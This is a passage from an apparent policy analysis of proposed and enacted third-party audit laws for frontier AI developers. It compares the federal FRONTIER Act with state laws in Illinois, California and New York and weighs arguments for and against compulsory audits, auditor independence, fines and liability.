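OpenAI prefers a federal audit requirement because Congress can set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said in a statement quoted by MLex (2026). In June the company published its own blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) analyses provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It later endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the audit laws in Illinois and California.

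Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, would require every covered developer to have at least one qualified outside evaluator publish a review of its tests and risk reports. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. The government could block or deter dangerous deployments, and fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The FRONTIER Act's usual maximum fine is $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million a year, regardless of the company's size.

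Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as its own framework. It's unclear whether the FRONTIER Act meets that standard. The bill has higher thresholds and flat fines, but it goes further than Anthropic asked by having licensed auditors judge whether safeguards are adequate.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further. It called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies, and for government power to block risky training as well as deployment. Amodei also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. That would help auditors, who otherwise risk reporting on a model the company has already replaced. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules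 an industry shapes for its own benefit.

BSA, a software trade group, is more cautious, telling MLex that California was creating a separate regime while national and international AI standards were still developing. BSA was talking about California, but a federal mandate would face the same shortage of standards.

### When developers would volunteer anyway

The law may not need to require audits if safe developers can profit from proving that they are safe. Suppose three developers sell models whose safety is worth 90, 60 and 30 to a buyer. Only the developers know how safe each model is, so buyers pay the average, 60, for any unaudited model. An audit costs 10 and reveals how much a model's safety is worth.

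Suppose three developers sell models worth 90, 60 and 30 to buyers, with safer models worth more, and an audit costs 10. Without audits, buyers can't tell the models apart, so they pay the average of 60 for each. The safest developer will pay for an audit because it then ends up with 80 instead of 60. Buyers then know that the two unaudited models are worth 45 on average. The middle developer also volunteers, because an audit leaves it with 50 instead of 45. The least safe developer refuses, because its model now sells for 30 and an audit would leave it with 20, but buyers can infer from its refusal that its model is the least safe. Economists call this process unravelling.

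If the audit costs 20, unravelling stops after the safest developer, which still volunteers because it gets 70 with an audit and 60 without one. The middle developer would get 40 with an audit and 45 without one, so it stays unaudited. Buyers then pay 15 too little for its model and 15 too much for the worst one. With these numbers, the middle developer volunteers only if an audit costs less than 15, and the safest only if it costs less than 30.

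Even a cheap audit may attract no developers. If buyers can't understand the report, an audited model still sells for 60 and the developer has wasted its money. The same is true if the model endangers only strangers, because buyers have little reason to pay more for other people's safety. An audit normally raises the safest developer's price by 30, but if buyers bear less than a third of the harm, the increase is less than 10 and doesn't cover even the cheaper audit.

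The fee is unlikely to deter frontier developers from voluntary audits. Brundage and colleagues' highest estimates were several million dollars a year, while every company subject to the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would have spent at least $1 billion on AI. Leaked secrets, delays and embarrassing findings could cost much more. But the bigger obstacles are probably that few customers can judge a report on sabotage risk and that most victims of an engineered pandemic would not be customers.

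A mandate adds little when audits are cheap and readable and buyers bear the harm. If an audit costs 10, the worst developer would have to pay to reveal what buyers had already worked out. If it costs 20, a mandate would give buyers new information, but the two reluctant developers would pay a total of 40, and the audits alone would make no model safer. The benefit would have to come from the worst developer improving its model once buyers could tell it apart from better ones.

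The case for a mandate is much stronger when the harm falls on outsiders, but an audit alone is not enough in those cases. Customers who don't care about the result won't act on it, so a regulator must be able to fine the company or stop the model. The FRONTIER Act allows this for broken promises and imminent catastrophes. It does much less about safeguards that an IVO finds inadequate but not immediately dangerous.

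### Arguments for compulsion

Participation in voluntary audits has been selective so far. Defenders of the voluntary approach can rightly point to its speed, since the White House accord brought in Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX within weeks while the FRONTIER Act sat in committee. But Microsoft, which took part in the August review, is not among the six signatories, and the signatories can choose a narrow audit or leave the accord. Willing companies also set their own terms. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

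A mandate would also protect people who have no contract with a developer and no way to demand evidence from it. Opponents can answer that injured people can already sue, which gives companies a reason to be careful. The threat of lawsuits works reasonably well for ordinary accidents but poorly for catastrophes.

Supporters also worry that a company will choose a lenient auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says AI safety claims still depend entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company under review, fears losing future invitations, and writes a favourable report. Bak-Coleman says the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of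 evaluation organisations, would not catch pending job offers and cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage.

Requiring audits could by itself make leniency worse. A company that volunteers for an audit may want a demanding auditor to impress people, whereas one that hires an auditor only because the law requires it has reason to look for a lenient one. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would still choose and pay their auditors, and the evidence on that arrangement from older professions is discouraging. The bill has some safeguards. The under secretary could order another assessment to check an IVO's finding, and would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had given proper warning and the company had ignored it. The Federation proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. The risk of leniency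 is therefore mainly an argument for controlling how companies select and pay auditors, which the government could do without making audits compulsory.

### Arguments against compulsion

Opponents say it is too early for a federal audit requirement because nobody has agreed on what an AI auditor should check. CDT finds little agreement even on which risks matter most and how they might arise. The FRONTIER Act requires yearly auditors to follow "generally accepted" approaches, which barely exist for frontier AI, and gives the government 180 days to write the rules for IVOs.

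Supporters can reply that standards rarely appear before somebody needs them. Desai describes one under development for AI agents, in which the accountants' body AICPA and the firm AIUC combine a conventional security examination with quarterly technical tests. The FRONTIER Act also allows for delay, since no company would need an IVO until a year after the government had licensed one that could take new clients. This reply is good for the compliance audit, where the company's own framework supplies the criteria, but weaker for the IVO assessment, because 180 days of rule-writing won't produce a reliable way to weigh a model's benefits against the risk of a catastrophe.

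A mandate could also create false confidence. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system, and a legal requirement's official status would make that more likely. Access doesn't solve the problem either, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. An auditor who arrives months after a decision needs such records to find out what staff knew when they made it. The bill requires companies to keep their audit reports but doesn't specify what they must log while training a model.

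CDT lists eight factors that effective third-party assessment requires. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential ways harm arises, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The FRONTIER Act is open to the second criticism because it deliberately covers only catastrophes. It may also be open to the third, because it exempts IVO reports held by the government from freedom-of-information requests and shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Many firms might refuse the work without that shield, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but it also means that a careless IVO risks little more than losing its licence.

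The best reply is that voluntary audits can also mislead people, and a law can at least require disclosure. An IVO would have to describe its scope, its methods and any limits on its access. Companies would have to explain their redactions, and the under secretary could review any that seemed too broad. METR's November report on Anthropic was not subject to such a review.

Cost is a more serious objection for small companies than for large ones. Desai warns that an expensive process would shut smaller firms out. The bill's spending thresholds exempt such firms from its audits, and a supporter quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* says tying coverage to heavy investment in AI research lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". For companies above the thresholds, the fees are tiny. Staff time would cost more, especially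 for a very large developer facing two overlapping audits, but the expense still seems small for a check on a possible catastrophe.

The security objection to compulsory audits is harder to dismiss. They would let more outsiders into more companies. The Commerce Department would also receive at least two full reports a year describing weaknesses at each of the largest developers, and those reports would be a target for foreign spies. Requiring auditors to read documents on site wouldn't protect the government's copies, and although the bill requires a secure method of submitting them, it leaves the details to regulators. Still, keeping auditors out is also risky, because a thief might discover poor security that an audit could have found.

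The remaining objection, which Sacks raised against Amodei's plan, is that the rules will favour incumbents. Suspicion is reasonable when OpenAI and Anthropic ask for regulation, since both already have safety teams and experience with outside evaluators, and federal rules would spare them from dealing with fifty different states. But the FRONTIER Act's audits would begin only after a company had spent $1 billion on AI, so they would hardly affect start-ups. They could burden a well-funded challenger more than an established company, though the challenger would still spend much more on computing power than on audits. A secret voluntary framework, shown first to the biggest companies, seems at least as likely to favour incumbents.

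### Liability, insurance and government testing

Congress could instead make developers pay for the harm they cause. Liability rewards safety rather than good paperwork, and it doesn't require agreement on how to audit a model. Its main weakness is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of a disaster costing $500 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer could pay at most $20 billion after a disaster, so its expected payment is at most $200 million, or 4% of the expected harm. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused the disaster, perhaps using evidence that only the developer holds.

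Compulsory insurance would bring in insurers as inspectors. They would have more reason to be strict than auditors who depend on repeat business, because they would have to pay the claims if they approved a reckless developer. However, insurers set prices from past losses, and there is no useful record of losses from AI catastrophes. They would also cap their cover, and any harm above the cap would still fall on the public. Their findings would normally stay private unless the law required publication.

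Government testers don't depend on fees from the companies they examine, and some can use classified knowledge of weapons that no private auditor should have. But they answer to the administration, which may choose undemanding tests if it opposes regulation. Under the June order, neither voters nor rival companies can read the framework to check whether the tests are demanding. Under the FRONTIER Act, private auditors would examine the models, while the government would license the auditors and decide whether to stop a model. Liability and insurance could still deal with smaller harms, because companies can afford to pay for them and insurers have some past losses to learn from.

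## Illinois: the first annual audit requirement

Illinois has already passed a law requiring audits, while the FRONTIER Act is still in committee. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The state Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as very similar to California's and New York's disclosure laws, apart from the audits. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement, still untested, begins a year later.

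### What the audit clause requires

The requirement applies to large frontier developers, those above the usual state thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in yearly revenue, including the revenue of affiliates. A training run counts as soon as it starts. The computing total includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. As with the FRONTIER Act, a company with low revenue is exempt, however much it has spent. A developer that passes the thresholds after the start date has 90 days to hire an auditor. The Illinois Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public report may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

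The auditor checks whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish a report with each new model. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

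The enacted text limits the audit to Section 10, as DLA Piper correctly reports. The rules on reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor has no duty to find out whether a company hid an incident from the state, unless the company committed in its own framework to reporting it. Some accounts make the audit sound broader. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general, and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* calls it a safety audit.

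An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists. Auditors need no licence or approval from the state. The rules on financial interests and fees match those in the FRONTIER Act, and the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The Illinois Act doesn't limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor, or stop the auditor's staff from taking jobs at the company afterwards.

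The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. As under the federal bill, the company may require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes. These restrictions will make it hard for the auditor to write a detailed report, or to defend it if the company disputes a finding.

The clause also mentions only "materials", while the FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to staff and systems as well. An Illinois auditor could argue that an interview or a test of the model was necessary, but a company might refuse. If Chiodo is right that auditors need access to people more than to documents, this is a significant gap.

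The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The report must name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kind of information they saw. The Act sets no minimum depth for the audit, so readers need these details to judge it. They should at least be able to tell if the auditor read only a dozen documents and spoke to nobody.

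Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself and may remove what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

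State officials may see no more than the public does. If they ask for the report, the company only has to show them the redacted version, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right to the full one. But the Act exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit. If a company redacted as much as Anthropic did from METR's November report, officials might have to sue before they could check whether the redactions were justified.

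The requirement could change before it starts. Miller (2026), in *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation*, reports that technology lobbyists plan to seek amendments. The Act also lets a company comply with a federal law instead if that law requires third-party audits and the state designates it as equivalent or stricter. The FRONTIER Act might therefore replace the Illinois audit even if courts decided it did not override state law.

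### Following a framework and being safe

The auditor checks whether a company kept its promises. Section 10 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects model weights, but it sets no standard for what the company promises on any of them.

Suppose a company's framework says that it will give each new model 100 multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, and add safeguards if the model answers more than 95 correctly. A new model gets 90 right, so the company releases it without extra safeguards. But in a long conversation, the model can guide an amateur through practical steps that the questions didn't cover. The auditor confirms that the company ran the test before the release, recorded the score, published a summary and put a senior manager in charge. The company passes the audit, and the auditor has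 no duty to say that the test was poor or the limit too high.

Suppose a more careful competitor sets its limit at 60 and promises to repeat the test every month after release, but forgets to do so in August. If the auditor considers the lapse material, the report must describe it, and the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million. The competitor could most easily avoid the same trouble next year by deleting the monthly test from its framework. The Act permits this as long as the company publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

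Supporters can answer that a weak promise is easier to criticize once an auditor has verified that the company follows it. Without an audit, a critic can't be sure that the company uses the limit of 95, and the company can hint that its private practice is stricter. After the audit, the critic knows that 95 is the working rule and can compare it with the competitor's 60, so that customers and legislators can judge the difference for themselves.

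That only works if the framework contains specific commitments. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) criticizes several companies for making commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A company could also set a precise limit and then redact it, in which case the public would learn only that the company had stayed within the limit, not what the limit was.

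The NYU center defends the audit's modest scope by arguing that experts still disagree about how to measure safety. This is a good argument for starting with compliance, since an auditor can at least establish whether a company ran a test. It is a less convincing reason to stop there, and the center itself wants other states to set substantive standards for frameworks.

The ban on false statements strengthens the audit somewhat, because the ban is part of Section 10 and so falls within the audit. The company with the weak test could not tell customers that its model gives no help with biological weapons if its own staff had seen the model provide such help. An auditor who took the ban seriously would compare the company's public claims about risk with its internal evidence. METR could make this kind of comparison because it had access to Anthropic's private risk report.

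However, the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a company that honestly relied on a bad test might have a defence. An auditor might also read the clause narrowly and check only that the framework exists and that staff follow it.

### Auditing standards that don't exist yet

The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of a set of rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover matters such as planning the work and gathering enough evidence, but they were not written to define what evidence would show that a company had tested an AI model properly, and frontier AI safety has no equivalent set of rules.

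Three trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill partly for this reason. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies, as supporters of a federal requirement do, that the law will create demand for standards. It adds that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare.

The center is probably right about the simpler parts of a framework. Compliance auditors in other fields already know how to sample records, interview responsible staff and check whether a company followed a written procedure. They could use those methods to verify the 100-question test. It would be much harder to audit a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards to a model that might help with cyberattacks. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the company had kept that promise, with no rule to settle the matter.

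The wording of the Act leaves more room for disagreement. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially complied", "material deviations" or "internal controls", and it did not tell any state body to write rules for the audits. The attorney general therefore couldn't easily show that a lenient auditor had broken an accepted standard, and the Act contains no penalty for auditors.

The NYU center suggests that the emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires audits. A few published trials would help establish a common method more than another year of discussion would, although companies have little reason to publish a trial that goes badly.

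### What a violation costs

The attorney general can sue a large developer that skips its audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a banned false statement, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Nobody else can sue under the Act.

The larger fine, $3 million, is 0.6% of the $500 million in revenue at which the requirement begins, so even the smallest company covered could afford it. For the biggest developers, it is trivial. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $3 million in about 23 minutes.

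Several violations could cost more, but the Act has no rule for counting them. If a company released ten models without running a test it had promised, a court might find one violation or ten. Ten would cost at most $28 million, which is less than four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

A fine may also be cheaper than a good audit. A company that skipped its first Illinois audit would owe at most $1 million, the least that Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. A well-known developer probably wouldn't skip the audit, because the violation would be obvious and embarrassing. But it could legally save money by hiring a cheap auditor to do a shallow audit.

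Publicity is likely to be the stronger penalty. A company that materially deviates from its framework must post a report of the deviations on its website, subject to redactions, and send a copy to the official who can sue it. The Act leaves other legal remedies intact, so someone injured by a model could try to use the report as evidence in an ordinary lawsuit.

### Yearly audits and monthly releases

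Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, a developer would release about 30 models between annual audits.

The delay could be more than a year. Suppose an audit covers all of 2028, the auditor finishes in March 2029 and the company publishes the report in April. If the company skipped a safety test for a model it released in January 2028, the public would find out 15 months after the release, when few people might still be using the model. Until then, the public would have only the company's own report on the model, which the company must publish by the day of release. The Act doesn't require an outsider to check that report first.

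A yearly audit is better suited to things that change slowly. An auditor can learn whether the manager in charge of safety has ever delayed a release, or whether staff tend to skip tests when a deadline is close. If the company skipped tests for six of its 30 models, that is useful evidence about the next 30, though it comes too late to affect the release of those six. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments would shorten the wait, but many models would still be released before they were examined.

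### Earlier audit clauses in California and New York

The Illinois clause closely follows the wording of two earlier bills, both of which called for a yearly independent audit of compliance with "the requirements of this section". In SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), that section also required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. An auditor would therefore have had to consider whether the model was too dangerous to release. Illinois kept the audit without the ban, which turned a partial safety audit into a compliance audit.

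SB 1047 would also have required a developer's safety protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to tell easily whether the developer had followed it. The state would have written rules for the audits and could have fined auditors who broke them deliberately or recklessly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he agreed that safety protocols were necessary but objected that the bill was not based on empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

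The committee then proposed adding a narrower audit to SB 53, the bill that became California's disclosure law. Auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law contains no audit requirement (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

New York dropped the audit clause from its RAISE Act even earlier. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required yearly audits and banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators removed the audits before they passed the bill in June 2025, after concerns about cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). The NYU center incorrectly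 writes that New York passed the requirement before dropping it. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, the amounts Illinois later adopted.

Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state Senate, is trying to restore outside checks with the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026). Like the Illinois clause, the bill would measure companies against their own frameworks, but it would fix several of the clause's weaknesses. The outside verifier would have to report where a framework is too unclear to assess, whether the company's redactions are legal, and whether its public statements conflict with the verifier's findings. The verifier, rather than the company, would publish the summary.

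| Bill | What the auditor would check | Who could see the full report | State control of auditors | Maximum fine for a repeat violation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety protocol, reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases | Attorney general, on request | Audit rules and fines | 30% of the computing cost of training the model, if the violation caused or threatened harm | Vetoed |
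| New York RAISE Act, as introduced (2025) | Safety protocol and the ban on unreasonably risky deployment | Attorney general, on request | None | 15% of the computing cost of training the developer's frontier models | Passed without the audit |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Framework and the other duties in Section 10 | No explicit right for officials | None | $3 million | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
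| New York S10373 (2026) | Framework, its clarity, redactions and public statements | Attorney general and a state office, on request | Accreditation compulsory from 2029 | $3 million | In committee |

In a memo reproduced in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, Gounardes argues that companies have a reason to cut corners on safety when they suspect their rivals are doing so. Audits could help even if regulators never imposed a fine, because each company could read evidence that the others were keeping their promises. But a company would learn little from a rival's audit if the rival's framework was weak or the summary left out important details.

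S10373 has made little progress. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) records only its referral to the Senate's technology committee on 15 May. The matching bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), went to a committee on 29 July. The legislative session ends with the year, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills in 2027 unless both chambers act within weeks.

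## California: approved auditors without compulsory audits

California has started by regulating auditors, whereas Illinois required audits before anyone had settled who was fit to do them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct.

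Neither law requires any company to be audited, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements". The enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly rules out any duty to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing or operating an AI system. The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, also presents the framework as voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

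California legislators have tried to require audits, but they dropped the audit clause from SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists similar clauses removed from bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, by what standards, and how to keep auditors independent and competent. The two new laws provide part of that framework.

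### Which audits the register covers

AB 1405 applies to a "covered AI audit". The enacted text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The 2025 version covered only audits that a state statute required. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) noted that no state statute required one at the time, so the bill would not have applied to any audits.

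The final definition includes voluntary audits. An auditor who checks whether a large developer follows its safety framework would probably have to register, because California's SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. A tester who only measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon probably wouldn't have to. Much of METR's work at Anthropic could also fall outside the register, because METR has mostly assessed risk rather than compliance.

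### One auditor's route through the scheme

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency, which must open the register by then. A firm that wants to audit frontier developers must pay an annual fee and list the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, and the standards it applies. It must also explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, although it can redact trade secrets.

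The agency publishes this information and gives the firm a number to print on its advertisements. The firm doesn't have to pass an exam or hold a professional certificate to register. AB 1405 requires the people on each audit to have the necessary skills between them, but the agency doesn't have to check this before registering the firm. The agency's website must state that registration is not an endorsement.

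The firm then applies to become an IVO. Under SB 813 the agency must publish its requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028, a year before the register has to open, but it has no deadline for designating the first IVO. The firm submits its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider at least whether the firm can assess AI risks and justify its methods, whether it has enough technical expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is free of the auditee's control. Before it sets the criteria, the agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Auditees will therefore help decide who is fit to audit them. This creates a conflict of interest, but auditees also employ many of the people who understand the systems.

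Next, a developer chooses the firm and pays it, as in Illinois. SB 813 doesn't let the fee depend on the result. Under AB 1405, the firm can't audit a system that it helped to design or run. It also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. AB 1405 also bars the people doing the audit from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the developer while they work on it.

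Auditors could accept a job offer the day after they finish an audit. The 2025 version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months, but legislators removed that restriction. The final rule prohibits the pending job offer that Bak-Coleman worried about, but does little to prevent an unspoken understanding that an offer will follow.

The firm's report must cover its results, the evidence for them, possible remedies for each deficiency, and anything it couldn't examine. The report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Illinois, by contrast, will require a summary and a redacted copy. The firm must keep the report and the supporting evidence for at least ten years.

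An IVO also reports to the agency and the Legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report describes the IVO's standards and methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding. It doesn't have to include any audit results, so the public might not learn whether any developer passed.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's standards and cover the required subject matter. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. These provisions avoid putting accountants under two sets of ethical rules, but general standards for accountants don't cover how to test an AI safeguard.

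The firm could lose its IVO designation for ignoring appropriate standards, misrepresenting its work, having a conflict of interest, keeping poor records or having weak cybersecurity, among other reasons. The agency still has to write the procedure for revoking designations. Removal from the register would hurt the firm more, because it could no longer sell covered audits. The agency can remove the firm for any violation of AB 1405, but must first give it written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. The agency may also refer the case to the attorney general. Neither law sets a fine for a bad audit.

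The larger difficulty is detecting violations. The agency may investigate after it receives a complaint, but AB 1405 doesn't provide for routine inspections. Few outsiders will have read the report, and a developer that wanted a lenient audit won't complain about getting one, so the most likely source of complaints is the auditor's own employees. AB 1405 forbids firms to silence them or retaliate against them for reporting violations, which may be one of its more important provisions.

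The firm can remain an IVO even if no developer hires it. SB 813 sets no minimum number of audits and provides no money for them. The firm would still pay its registration fee and file annual reports about methods it hadn't used. Its California designation might help it find work elsewhere by persuading a developer that it is competent to do the audit Illinois requires.

### What an audit is worth in court

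SB 813 gives developers one legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can cite the audit as evidence that it was careful, but the injured person can still argue that the developer was careless.

This is a weak incentive, because courts would probably have considered a good audit without the clause. The clause also doesn't distinguish between audits by IVOs and audits by other firms, so a developer gains nothing extra in court by choosing an IVO. An audit can even hurt the company that paid for it. The Senate Judiciary Committee argued in 2025 that audits create a paper trail showing whether a company exercised reasonable care. If the auditor warned of a flaw and the developer ignored it, an injured person's lawyer would want to see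 that paper trail, and the auditor has to keep it for ten years.

Early drafts of SB 813 offered developers much more legal protection. According to the bill history on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time to certify models as acceptably safe. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff produced enough evidence to rebut this. Legislators had removed this presumption by the summer of 2026, and the Assembly committee's amendments added the present clause in July.

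Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of facing claims worth $200 million, and would lose 40% of the time. It would pay an average of $4 million a year. An audit that a court merely takes into account might cut its chance of losing to 35%, saving $500,000. A presumption of reasonable care might cut it to 10%, saving $3 million. If the audit costs $1 million, the developer will buy one only if the audit earns the presumption.

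The argument for stronger legal protection is that a voluntary scheme has to offer companies something, and many of them fear lawsuits more than they value a certificate. Andrew Freedman is the chief executive of Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. In ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, he says independent verification "gives companies a credible way to show their system safeguards work as intended". A developer might well pay for verification even without legal protection if its customers insist on it.

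The same numbers also support an argument against the presumption. Injured people would lose the $3 million in compensation that the developer saves, whether or not the audit made the model any safer. The developer could save up to $3 million a year by finding a certifier willing to approve its model, and certifiers competing for its business would have a reason to approve it. The developer would also have less reason to take precautions that the certifier didn't require. The early drafts gave some protection against this by requiring that the certificate be valid when the injury happened and that certifiers withdraw certificates from models that fell below their requirements. An injured person could also try to prove that the developer was careless, but the company would hold most of the evidence.

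Dropping the presumption was probably right, because the presumption would have given certificates a large legal value before anyone had agreed on what a certifier should test. But without it, SB 813 depends on developers wanting an audit for other reasons.

### A register without standards

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, arguing that the state was registering auditors before it knew what a good audit was. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of a Senate hearing, the Chamber's witness said that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust". In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, the Chamber and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted certified professionals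 who could face legal consequences for misconduct.

TechEquity Action replied that the bill would itself help to create standards, an argument that supporters of the Illinois law later made too. At the same hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, called the bill "a good first step". Oakland Privacy said that companies that have never hired an AI auditor need somewhere to look for one.

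SB 813 was supposed to supply the missing standards. In the version before the Assembly committee in July 2026, a seven-member state commission would have written two sets, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for advanced safety. The Chamber objected to this too, arguing that seven people couldn't know enough about medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. It preferred established standards bodies, which draw on thousands of specialists. TechNet, another trade group, warned that developers might face incompatible "best practices" because Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own schemes.

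Legislators then removed the commission and both sets of standards. The agency must still set criteria for IVOs and ask its working groups to help identify standards, but it does not have to write any for AI systems. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

So the Chamber's first objection still largely holds, partly because the Legislature accepted its second. In 2029, one registered auditor might spend three months testing a developer's safeguards while another reads the safety policy and interviews two managers. Both would have a state registration number. The published procedures should help an expert tell the two audits apart, but a small business choosing an AI supplier may see only the number. Evaluators want more than this. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson,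 2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

### The ASSURE Act

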